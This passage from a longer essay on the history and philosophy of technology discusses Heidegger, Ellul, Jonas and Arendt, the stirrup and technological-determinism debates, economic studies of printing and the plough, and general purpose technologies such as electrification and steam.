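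A law on dams would not change any of this, so Heidegger looks for a remedy in thought and language, and in the older sense of *techne* as a way of bringing something to light. Daniel finds that insufficient and adds a return to practical craftwork. It is hard to say what would count against Heidegger's diagnosis. The condition he describes is at least not unique to the age of machines, since the Roman landowner Varro, writing on farming in the first century BC, listed slaves as the kind of farm equipment that can speak.

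Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, used *technique* to mean any method that people have reasoned out as the most efficient in its field. This covers advertising, office administration and the training of athletes as well as machinery. He argued that once somebody finds the most efficient way to do a thing, others feel bound to adopt it and gradually stop asking what the thing was for. In *The Technological System*, he describes the technological environment spreading through the natural one like a tumour, as suburbs spread through farmland. Jonas similarly says that the city, once an enclave in nature, now covers the earth.

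Jonas and Ellul disagreed about the remedy. Jonas wanted public policy, but Ellul thought the modern state was itself an arrangement of techniques, whose officials would govern technology by whatever method was most efficient. Ellul offered no programme, only the hope that people who understood their position might choose not to use some of their power. The weak point in his argument is the idea of efficiency, which means nothing until somebody says what the method should be efficient at. A slaughterhouse might process the most carcasses per hour or cause the least suffering per animal, and nobody can choose between these aims by calculation, so the method still serves somebody's purpose, even if nobody discusses it.

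Hannah Arendt, a friend of Jonas, began from a distinction close to Aristotle's. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she says that making has a definite beginning and end, so a carpenter finishes the table and can break it up if it is no good, while acting among other people starts a chain of events that nobody can predict or undo. According to Ashcroft's *Technology, Modernity, and the Possibility of Historical Understanding* (2024), Arendt thought that the idea of process separated the modern age from the past more than any other idea. After Galileo's telescope discredited the plain evidence of the senses, scientists turned from what things are to how they come about. The machines of the Industrial Revolution still made objects from materials that nature supplied, but with atomic power, people started processes of their own and released them into the human world. Through this "acting into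 nature", as Arendt called it, making became as open-ended as acting.

Arendt thought that people can repair some of what they start in human affairs by forgiving one another, and can limit the uncertainty by making promises, but neither works on a radioactive isotope. Her remedy was for citizens to "think what we are doing" in public instead of leaving it to scientists. She valued such discussion for its own sake, while Jonas cared first about the outcome and doubted whether elected governments could deliver it. She also dated the decisive change later than he did, to the atom bomb. That date is open to question, because farmers who bred wheat from wild grass or let goats loose on an island had also started natural processes they could not reverse.

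### Did ancient crafts leave nature as they found it?

Jonas writes that man's inroads into nature were superficial "as seen by himself", which is a claim about what the Greeks believed. But a few lines earlier he states as fact that men could not harm the elements, and his contrast between ancient and modern action depends on this being true, not just widely believed.

Irrigation in Mesopotamia is a hard case for Jonas. River water carries a little salt, and where the ground drains badly, the salt stays behind when the water evaporates. In *Salt and Silt in Ancient Mesopotamian Agriculture* (1958), Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that this slowly spoiled the farmland of what is now southern Iraq. Around 3500 BC, farmers there grew about as much wheat as barley. Barley tolerates salt better, and by 1700 BC wheat had disappeared from the south. Marvin Powell, a historian of Mesopotamia,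 later disputed how far the salt had advanced. But if Jacobsen and Adams are roughly right, the case closely fits Jonas's description of *modern* technology. Each farmer watered his own field for a good reason, the effects added up, and his descendants had to farm in conditions he had never faced.

Other effects were widespread. In 1994 Sungmin Hong and colleagues reported that Greenland ice from about 500 BC to AD 300 contains roughly four times the natural level of lead, which they traced to Greek and Roman smelting. In a 2019 survey by Lucas Stephens and colleagues, more than 250 archaeologists judged that foragers, farmers and herders had transformed much of the planet's land by 3,000 years ago.

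Some ancient writers noticed large changes to the land. In the *Critias*, Plato compares Attica to the bones of a wasted body and mentions bare hills that had once supplied roof timber, though he blames floods for the lost soil. Pliny the Elder, in his *Natural History*, describes gold miners in Spain who tunnelled under a mountain until it collapsed and then washed the rubble away. He says the miners look on as conquerors at the ruin of nature, and that their debris has pushed the coastline out to sea.

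So the Greeks and Romans could think of craft as bounded even though the effects of some crafts were not. Jonas could accept this evidence and still argue that modern effects are larger and faster, and that people now know about them. But he would have to give up the claim that modern action is new in kind, which is part of his reason for saying that earlier ethics has nothing to offer. His conclusion about policy would still hold, because a Mesopotamian canal district also needed a drainage rule that no single farmer could supply. The evidence is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that returning to the Greek idea of craft would make technology harmless, since that idea did not do so in antiquity.

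### Why ancient technology moved slowly

The picture of classical cultures that had all the tools they wanted resembles an older view among historians, best known from Moses Finley's *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965). Finley's list of Greek and Roman inventions included the screw, the water-mill, blown glass, concrete and the torsion catapult, and he thought it short for a great civilisation over some fifteen centuries. The water-mill existed by the first century BC, yet on his reading of the evidence few people used one for another three hundred years. He attributed this to the priorities of rich men rather than to stupidity. They wanted land and standing, had slaves or tenants to do the work, and gave little thought to raising output. Finley liked a Roman story about a man who invented unbreakable glass and showed it to the emperor Tiberius, who had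 him killed in case gold lost its value. Finley was struck most by the fact that the inventor had gone to an emperor for a reward rather than to an investor for capital.

The archaeologist Kevin Greene objected in *Technological Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2000) that Finley had relied on upper-class authors, who seldom wrote about mills. Excavators had meanwhile found water-mills in many parts of the Roman Empire, some from its first two centuries, along with better presses for oil and wine and elaborate equipment for draining mines. Greene also thought it unfair to measure Rome against industrial Britain and then ask what had gone wrong. The archaeology seems to support him on the spread of devices, and the lead in the ice suggests large-scale metalworking. Finley's point about motives is harder to settle by excavation, because the wide use of mills does not show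 that their owners were looking for better ones.

Even on Greene's account, ancient technology improved far more slowly than technology has since 1800. Jonas explains the difference by people's purposes, saying that they stopped when they had what they wanted. The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains it by knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he separates knowing how to do a thing from knowing why it works, and argues that a technique soon stops improving if nobody knows why it works. One of his examples is canned food. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, worked out around 1800 that food keeps if it is sealed in a jar and boiled, but nobody knew why until Louis Pasteur's work on microbes in the 1860s. Canners whose tins went bad had to rely on trial and error until the 1890s, when Samuel Prescott and William Underwood used bacteriology to work out how hot the cans had to be and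 for how long.

Artillery helps to separate the two explanations, since a king at war never has a catapult that is good enough. Philo of Byzantium, who wrote a manual on the subject in the third century BC, says that the kings of Egypt paid for long experiments in Alexandria. These produced a formula for stone-throwers:

$$d = 1.1\,\sqrt[3]{100\,m}$$

Here *m* is the weight of the stone in minas (a mina was a little under half a kilogram), and *d* is the width, in finger-breadths, of the hole holding the twisted cord that powered the machine. A ten-mina stone needs a hole of eleven fingers, and a stone eight times as heavy needs a hole twice as wide. The rule came from planned research with a budget, which Jonas said the ancients lacked. That research appeared where demand had no natural limit, which supports his idea that purpose matters. But the engineers found the rule by trial, without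 a theory of elasticity, and Mokyr would expect progress to run out under those conditions. This is only one case, and a military one, so it is limited evidence.

Mokyr and Jonas give similar accounts of what happens once science and technology have joined. In an essay for VoxEU, Mokyr writes that each technical solution disturbs something else and so creates further needs, as when bacteria become resistant to drugs. This is very nearly the endless process Jonas describes, but Mokyr sees it as mostly good. In PBS's *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, he admits that technical advances caused London's smog and warmed the climate, but argues, "As we know more, we can push back against the pushback."

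Mokyr's reply addresses Jonas's premise that our ability to predict technology's effects lags behind our power to cause them. The chemistry that produced chlorofluorocarbons also enabled Molina and Rowland to discover, about forty-four years later, that these compounds threatened the ozone layer. The layer is now slowly recovering, so in that case the knowledge came in time. Mokyr gives good reasons to expect that such knowledge will usually come, but he does not rule out Jonas's worry that it will come too late to repair the damage.

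## How one invention is said to change an age, and how the claim is tested

Jonas and Mokyr were writing about technology as a whole. A more familiar kind of claim is that a single invention brought about a new age. In aphorism 129 of the first book of his *Novum Organum* (1620), Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the face of the whole world, the first in learning, the second in war and the third in navigation. He added that "no empire, no sect, no star" seemed to have had more power over human affairs. Bacon wanted his readers to honour inventors and support research, so he had a reason to rate inventions highly. His claim that gunpowder changed war is easy to accept, but he gives no argument that this changed the state of the world.

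Claims like this can appear very early. In 1474 Werner Rolewinck, a monk in Cologne, wrote in a passage that VoxEU reprints that countless works once available to a few students were now "translated into all languages and scattered abroad among all the nations". European presses had been running for only about twenty-five years and still printed mostly in Latin, so his statement was a forecast written in the present tense.

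### Karl Marx's mills

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate on determinism. The remark is historically inaccurate about mills. People ground grain by hand long before there were feudal lords, and many medieval lords tried to stop the practice because they owned the water-mills and charged their tenants to use them. In 1331 the abbot of St Albans confiscated the townspeople's millstones and paved his parlour with them, and the townspeople dug them up during the revolt of 1381.

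Most commentators deny that Marx was a technological determinist. Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, argues that he was, and relies most on a compressed passage in Marx's preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). In that passage, Marx separates the *productive forces* from the *relations of production*. On Shaw's reading, the productive forces are tools, raw materials and people's ability to work, including their skill and knowledge. The relations of production cover how people work together and who owns what.

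In rough outline, the mechanism starts when people learn to produce more but the existing form of ownership stops them from fully using what they have learned, as when guild rules limit how many workers a master may employ. People do not want to give up what they have gained, so pressure builds to change the rules. The old ruling class resists, but in the long run the class that can use the new abilities wins. Law, politics and ideas then change to suit the new economic order.

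Shaw's quotations come from both Marx's early and late work and are hard to explain away. But in *Capital*, Marx also describes cases in which ownership came first and shaped the machinery. He describes how employers gathered handworkers under one roof before they had new machines to give them, and he says that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of arming employers against workers' revolts. Shaw replies that Marx allowed for influence in both directions but thought that productive forces were decisive in the long run. Marx may well have believed this, but it is difficult to test, because one can always say that a society that has not yet changed is going to. And since productive forces include skill and knowledge, Marx was at most a determinist about what people are able to produce, which depends on more than machinery such as mills.

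### Heilbroner's two theses

The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, found two theses in Marx's line. One is that inventions come in a fixed order, so the steam-mill has to follow the hand-mill. The other is that a technology imposes a particular form on the society that uses it.

Heilbroner believed in the fixed order, although he knew of no empirical studies of it. He thought that three things made it plausible. Several inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did when they both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Large leaps are rare, and nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Lastly, many scientists would, he supposed, be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. (This is the weakest of the three, since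 being willing to forecast is not the same as being right.)

He also explained the order, arguing that people can build only what the knowledge and workshops of their age allow. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-powered toy in the first century AD, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders, cast and bored accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes a good deal of accumulated capital.

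This is a good argument that some inventions must come after others. Heilbroner made the stronger claim that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", but his reasons do not establish this. For example, he said that no society could reach the hydroelectric plant without first mastering the steam-mill. Yet a hydroelectric plant has no steam engine and was developed from the water-wheel and the dynamo. He could answer that only an industry built on steam could have made the dynamos. Even so, we can infer very little about timing from a fixed order. About sixteen centuries passed between Hero's toy and the first steam engines that pumped out mines.

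Heilbroner was more careful about the second thesis. He argued that a technology determines the kind of workers and supervision it needs. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and keep their own hours, whereas factory hands had to be on the premises while the engine was running. But the engine did not determine who owned the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist and ran plants much like capitalist ones, and Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. He also repeated a warning from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had heard engineers say that the typewriter brought women into office work, even though Japanese offices employed women too and had hardly any typewriters.

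Heilbroner called his position a soft determinism and thought it applied mainly to Western society since about 1700. Before then, few societies had put much organised effort into improving production. Afterwards, markets spread new machines automatically, while governments had only rudimentary means of controlling the technology. If he was right, the sense that technology cannot be controlled comes from the institutions of a particular period, and stronger public control could end it.

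### The stirrup

Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), a short book which, according to *Determined disjunction* (2019), did much to create the study of medieval technology, contains perhaps the most closely examined claim of this kind. White argued that the stirrup led to feudalism. By feudalism he meant an arrangement in which a lord granted land to a vassal, who swore loyalty and fought for him on horseback. The German historian Heinrich Brunner had already traced feudalism to a new kind of cavalry, in 1887, as Gans (2002), in *The great stirrup controversy*, recounts. White added a device that was supposed to have made the cavalry possible. His argument, which Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, sets out along with the replies to it, has five links:

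1. The stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, and in the 730s their leader Charles Martel saw what it could do.
2. Stirrups brace the rider, so he can hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the galloping horse behind it. White called this mounted shock combat.
3. Horsemen who fought this way were so effective that the Franks turned from infantry to cavalry and took up a new type of spear.
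4. Few men could afford to fight on horseback. White put the price of one man's equipment at about twenty oxen. Charles therefore took land from the Church and granted it to warriors who would serve him mounted.
5. These grants grew into feudalism, which Charles's successors spread over much of Europe.

White said that a new device only opens a door and does not compel anyone to walk through it. But he also ended the chapter by saying that few inventions "have had so catalytic an influence on history" as the stirrup.

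Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in 1963 in "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough". Sawyer discussed the stirrup, and Hilton discussed White's similar argument that the heavy plough reshaped village life. Sawyer's main objection was that stirrups made new ways of fighting possible but not inevitable, and this applies to nearly every link in White's argument. Kelly DeVries, who later surveyed the debate, found Sawyer's criticism excessively harsh, according to the reading guide *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*. The more damaging evidence came in 1970, in articles by D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach.

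The first link has a problem with dates. The military historian Matthew Bennett wrote in 1995 that, to judge from pictures, Western riders did not use stirrups until at least the middle of the ninth century, but Charles Martel died in 741. Pictures are imperfect evidence, since artists of the period often copied older models, and a few riders may have had stirrups earlier. But White's argument requires Charles to have understood stirrups and equipped an army with them.

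Experimenters tested the second link directly. Peter Connolly used archaeological finds to reconstruct a Roman cavalry saddle with four horns that grip the rider, and published a successful version in 1986. The historian Ann Hyland, an expert rider, then tried one of his saddles on her own horse. They found that a rider without stirrups could sit firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance. This shows that mounted shock combat did not require stirrups, though it does not tell us what saddles the Franks used. Gans calls stirrups convenient for such fighting but not necessary.

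The third link requires cavalry to have taken over fairly quickly. At Charles's most famous victory, near Tours in 732, a chronicler writing in Spain some twenty years later described the northerners as standing firm like a wall, which suggests that they fought on foot. The French historian Philippe Contamine accepted that cavalry had become more important by the end of the eighth century, but thought the change was slow and uneven. More than three centuries after Charles, the Bayeux Tapestry shows Norman horsemen with stirrups, and many of them are throwing their lances or stabbing overhand.

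On the fourth link, Charles had other reasons to hand out land. He had won power in a civil war and needed followers, and a ruler short of cash could reward them with estates whether they fought on horseback or on foot. The fifth link is hard to state because many medievalists now doubt that feudalism was a single system. If later lawyers and historians assembled it from varied local arrangements, it has no starting date to compare with the arrival of the stirrup.

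Other places also fit White's claim poorly. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. White answered that they failed to grasp what the stirrup was for and lost to people who had. That answer works less well for the Byzantine Empire, whose cavalry manual of about 600 tells riders to have stirrups, and which went on paying its soldiers through a central treasury. Stirrups might lead to feudalism only where the state is too weak to collect taxes and pay an army. But then the state's weakness explains much of the result, and it could probably have led to grants of land without stirrups.

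A long chain is fragile for a purely arithmetical reason too. Suppose that each of White's five links is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The likelihood of the whole chain is then

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. A historian who finds every step of such a story believable can easily forget to do this sum.

The story persists despite the criticism. Hemming quotes a 2021 textbook that still says the stirrup led to a reliance on cavalry and a new class of full-time fighters. In *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, Walton (2019) thinks that military historians often give deterministic explanations without noticing, especially when they write about "military revolutions".

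### Four tests

The critics of the stirrup thesis in effect asked four questions, which apply to any claim that one invention brought about a new age. Did enough people have the invention before the change began? Did other places have it without changing in the same way, or change without having it? Could anything else that happened at the time explain the change? And what would probably have happened if nobody had invented it?

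The second question is difficult for all three of Bacon's inventions, because China had them first. The lecture notes *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) date movable characters there to around the year 1000. Most Chinese printers kept carving whole pages out of wood, which made sense for a script with thousands of characters. A defender of Bacon could say that movable type needed an alphabet to have its full effect, and many independent towns where printers could set up shop. This reply is reasonable, and it changes the claim to one about printing, alphabets and independent towns together. There is still some reason to single out printing, since Europe had had an alphabet for two thousand years and the press was new, just as people blame a fire on the match rather than on the oxygen that was already there.

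The hardest question is what would have happened otherwise, and people often confuse two versions of it. If Johannes Gutenberg had died young, somebody else would probably have worked out movable type before long, since others were trying in Avignon and Haarlem. How Europe would have developed with no printing at all is a separate question. Heilbroner's first thesis bears only on the question about the inventor. The more fixed the order of inventions, the less any one inventor matters, but the invention could have the same effect whoever made it.

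Nobody can rerun European history without the printing press. Economists have tried to get around this by comparing many places that had an invention with others that did not, and two such studies show how much the method can establish.

### Printing presses and the growth of cities

Economists had found no effect of printing on national income or productivity, and some thought that it must have been tiny because books were such a small part of the economy. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead. Hardly any records of city incomes survive, so he used population. More people died in the cities of the time than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, and it attracted them mostly when trade was good. He identified 205 cities where printers set up presses between 1450 and 1500, and measured growth as

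$$g = \ln\left(\frac{\text{population in 1600}}{\text{population in 1500}}\right)$$

A city that grew from 10,000 people to 12,100 would score about 0.19. Dittmar found an advantage of this size for printing cities during the sixteenth century, after allowing for differences in population, ports, rivers, universities, political institutions and other factors. In the century before 1500, the same cities had not outgrown others by more than chance could explain. The claim therefore does well on timing, where White's had the most trouble.

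Printers may still have picked towns that were about to prosper. To deal with this, Dittmar used the distance of each city from Mainz, where Gutenberg had his workshop. Casting good metal type required a particular alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades the recipe was a trade secret. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the craft in Mainz or from someone trained there, and they spread outwards from it. So a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press early, for a reason that had little to do with its prospects. Economists call a variable like this an *instrument*. The calculation is in essence a division:

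$$\text{effect of a press} = \frac{\text{effect of distance on growth}}{\text{effect of distance on getting a press}}$$

Doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having a press by about four percentage points, and it lowered growth by a smaller amount. Dividing the second effect by the first gives an advantage of 0.58, which Dittmar converts to 78 percentage points. This is three times his first estimate, but it is very uncertain. With a standard error of 0.29, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to a tripling of the city's relative size.

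The method works only if being near Mainz helped a city after 1500 solely through printing. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth in the fifteenth century, which is reassuring. Dittmar also repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. But those estimates vary widely (the one for Paris is −14.25), as they would if distance from those cities hardly predicted which cities had a press. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether being near Mainz mattered in other ways. Southern Germany, for example, had a boom in silver mining and banking at about this time, which Dittmar's controls for latitude, longitude and political institutions may not fully capture.

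He has a believable account of how the presses helped. From the 1480s, printers produced many arithmetic books for young people going into trade, with worked problems on interest, exchange rates and the division of profits. Later books explained double-entry bookkeeping. Books were heavy and easily ruined by damp, and carrying them the 360 or so kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added a fifth to their price, so a town with its own press could get them more cheaply and easily. If this account is right, port cities should have gained most, because merchants there had the most use for these skills. In a smaller group of 202 cities with complete records, ports with presses did grow far faster than ports without them, while the advantage inland was small and could have been chance. Only sixteen of those ports had a press, so the estimate for ports is based on very few cities.

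The advantage also faded. Before any adjustments, printing cities grew about 20 percentage points more than others between 1500 and 1600, but only 7 points more between 1500 and 1800. Dittmar attributes part of this decline to religious war, which emptied some flourishing German cities in the seventeenth century. He does not treat those wars as simple bad luck, because printers had helped to spread the Reformation and the quarrels that followed.

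### The plough and the work of women

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested a claim about a much slower effect. The economist Ester Boserup had suggested in 1970 that differences in women's roles go back to how people once farmed. A woman can use a hoe with a small child nearby and stop whenever she needs to. A plough takes strength in the arms and back, either to pull it or to control the animals, and oxen make a field dangerous for a child. Where people ploughed, men therefore did more of the farming and women worked more at home. Boserup proposed that this division of labour turned into a belief about where women belong, and that the belief persisted after people left farming.

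Alesina and his co-authors began with an atlas of 1,265 ethnic groups as observers had described them before industrialisation. On its five-point scale for women's share of farm work, groups with the plough scored 0.88 lower than similar groups without it. They then matched the groups to a map of today's languages and populations, and so estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed. Compared with a similar country where nobody had such ancestors, one where everybody did had

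- 12.4 percentage points fewer women in the labour force in 2000 (the average for all countries was about 51 per cent);
- 15.2 points fewer firms with a woman among the main owners;
- 4.8 points fewer women in parliament.

The result for parliament is the least secure. Without adjusting for how rich the countries are now, it is only about half as large and could be due to chance. The adjustment is questionable because ploughing may be part of the reason some of them became rich.

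Societies that already kept women at home might have adopted the plough more readily, so Alesina and his co-authors, like Dittmar, use an instrument, in their case soil and climate. Farmers who grow wheat, barley or rye gain a lot from ploughing because they have to prepare a large area in a short time. Sorghum and millet can grow on thin or sloping ground and benefit much less. Land suited to the first group of crops predicts both who adopted the plough and what people believe about women's work today, and the resulting estimates agree with the simpler ones. The study also compared children of immigrants in Europe and the United States who grew up under the same laws and in the same job markets. Those whose ancestors had used the plough held less equal views about men and women, and the women among them were less likely to have jobs. Some of the effect must therefore pass through families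 and not only through institutions.

This is about as strong as evidence for a very long-run effect gets, but it has limits, most of which Alesina and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all of western Europe used the plough, so it cannot explain why countries there differ from one another. The atlas rarely records when a group adopted the plough, and most of its descriptions date from the first half of the twentieth century. In a post on their publisher's blog, Alesina and colleagues also warn readers not to conclude that only history matters. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about a third in 1950 to about 60 per cent in 2000. That rise is roughly twice the gap the study associates with the plough, and it happened in fifty years, while the ancestry of the population changed comparatively little.

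### From an effect to an age

Both studies give good reason to think the inventions had effects. This rules out the extreme constructivist view that a technology does only what people want from it, since medieval farmers did not choose the plough to keep their distant descendants out of paid work. Neither study shows that its invention set the course of an age, and this kind of study could not show that.

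A comparison between cities measures only the differences between them. If cheap books changed how people everywhere in Europe thought, then cities without presses changed too, and the comparison leaves that change out. Historians who consider printing revolutionary mostly have this wider change in mind, so Dittmar's figures could be much too low for their purposes. The figures could also be too high if printing cities drew migrants who would otherwise have gone to other cities, since part of their advantage would then be those cities' loss. Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century, assuming no such loss. He reports evidence for this assumption, but the range is wide even if the assumption holds.

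The outcomes these studies measure are also narrower than the claims people want to support with them. The size of cities and the share of women in paid work are important, but Bacon meant more than either when he said that printing had changed the face of the world. A researcher could combine many such studies, on literacy, religion, science and government, into something like a verdict on printing, but it would still depend on which outcomes the researcher counted and what else was going on, as it did for the stirrup.

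These methods need places that went without the invention, and this requirement matters most for the question of control. Dittmar could estimate the effect of a press because 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had none in 1500, half a century after Gutenberg. People could evidently do without one for decades, though their cities grew more slowly. If every city had been forced to get a press within a year or two, he would have had nothing to compare. So the method works best on technologies that people could refuse or were slow to get, and least well on those that nobody could safely do without, as may have been true of cannon among rival states.

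## General purpose technologies and the delay before their effects

Steam engines, electric motors and computers, like the books that early printers sold, were a small part of the economy for decades after their invention, yet historians name whole ages after them. Many economists now explain this with the idea of a *general purpose technology*, one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. (The abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) On this account, the main effects normally take a long time to appear, because most of the benefit comes from later inventions by other people.

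### Inventions that reward one another

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explain the mechanism in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). They divide the economy into a sector that improves the technology and many sectors that apply it. Transistors, for example, had one of their first commercial uses in hearing aids, where small size and low power mattered more than price. A better transistor made it worth designing a better hearing aid, and sales of hearing aids gave transistor makers a reason to improve their product again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this *innovational complementarity*. They describe such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions", a passage quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

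The same mechanism causes delay. Suppose a better transistor would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $15 million to its buyers, but the maker could collect only $8 million through higher prices. The maker will not develop it, although its total value exceeds its cost. A hearing-aid firm has a similar problem, since its new design increases transistor sales, from which it earns nothing, and its purchases help pay for improvements that computer makers will use later. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that everyone tends to invent too little and too late, unless a large customer promises to buy. The American military did this for early semiconductors.

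Plato's flute player could tell the flute maker exactly what he needed. Nobody could do the same for the makers of the transistor, because most of the people who eventually used it did not yet know they would want one.

### Shafts, belts and motors

The economic historian Paul David (1990) made the electrification of American factories the standard example of this delay. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5 per cent of factory machinery, measured by power, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. David noted that about as much time had passed between those power stations and 1900 as between the first microprocessors and 1990. People who complained in 1990 that computers had done little for productivity might have been judging them too soon.

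*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) provides most of the details, drawing on what engineers and factory managers wrote at the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, work stopped throughout the building.

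At first, managers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some new factories adopted *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. This typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But energy was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even saving a quarter of the coal lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

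*Unit drive* put a motor on every machine, which removed the need for shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less far. Cranes could run overhead where belts had been in the way, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried tons of metal. The Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging the building. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told a meeting in 1901 that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

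Some of these witnesses sold electrical equipment, and managers disappointed with their motors were less likely to speak at engineering meetings. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent is therefore probably too high for an average factory. But unit drive often required five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, so manufacturers must have had reasons other than a lower coal bill to pay for it.

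David and Wright explain why most factory owners waited. An owner whose steam-driven mill still worked would have had to scrap both the building and the engine to get the full benefit, which the gain seldom justified. Electricity from the large regional utilities also did not become much cheaper in real terms until after about 1914. In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start. The share of factory power that came from electric motors rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

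Economists measure the result with *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few inventions in particular industries.

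Electricity was one of several possible causes of the surge. Labour became scarce when the First World War stopped mass immigration from Europe and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use workers better and keep them longer. Ford's assembly line was spreading at the same time. David and Wright think the surge came from all of these together. By the tests that critics applied to the stirrup, the electrical explanation does well on timing and mechanism, but nobody can say how much of the 5 per cent would have happened with high wages but no electric motors.

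### Why a fast-growing technology can add little

*Growth accounting* is a way of estimating how much a technology adds directly to growth. With slightly simplified notation, the usual formula is

$$c = s\,k + w\,a$$

where

- *c* is what the technology adds to the yearly growth of output per worker;
- *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of the equipment;
- *k* is the yearly growth in the amount of that equipment per worker;
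- *w* is the output of the sector that supplies the technology, as a share of national output;
- *a* is the yearly growth in that sector's own efficiency.

The first product covers the effect of having more of the equipment. It uses the income share as a weight because, in a competitive market, people pay about as much for a machine's services as those services add to output. The second product covers the sector's ability to supply more from the same resources.

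Suppose that a new kind of engine earns its owners 0.5 per cent of national income, and that the number of engines per worker grows by 10 per cent a year. The industry that supplies engine power makes up 1 per cent of the economy and becomes 5 per cent more efficient every year. The engines then add

$$0.005 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 5 = 0.1$$

percentage points a year, which few people would notice. Thirty years later, both shares are ten times as large, but both growth rates have halved. The contribution is now

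$$0.05 \times 5 + 0.10 \times 2.5 = 0.5$$

percentage points. The technology matters five times as much as before, although it is improving half as fast.

### Steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) applied this method to Britain, calculating how many percentage points steam added to annual growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Together |
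|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The peak came 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by almost 23 per cent a year, but railway profits were only about 0.6 per cent of national income. Weighted by that share, the growth in railway capital added just 0.14 percentage points a year.

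Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive for a long time. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam and 120,000 of water power, and steam did not match water until around 1830. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but textile mills could not run them economically until manufacturers had a better boiler in the 1840s. By 1870 the yearly cost had fallen to £8 per horsepower, and Britain had around two million horsepower of steam.

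This evidence counts against Karl Marx's claim that the steam-mill gives you a society with the industrial capitalist. Britain already had plenty of industrial capitalists in 1800, and many of their mills ran on water power. Crafts concludes that an account of nineteenth-century growth based mainly on steam is "surely misconceived".

Crafts also compared steam with computers and telecommunications, which added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That is well above steam's contribution in its best period, yet during those years the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much so soon. Part of the gap between computers and steam comes from how statisticians measure prices, since the American figures treat a faster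 computer for the same money as a price cut. Crafts estimates that this accounts for a little under 0.2 points, which still leaves computers ahead.

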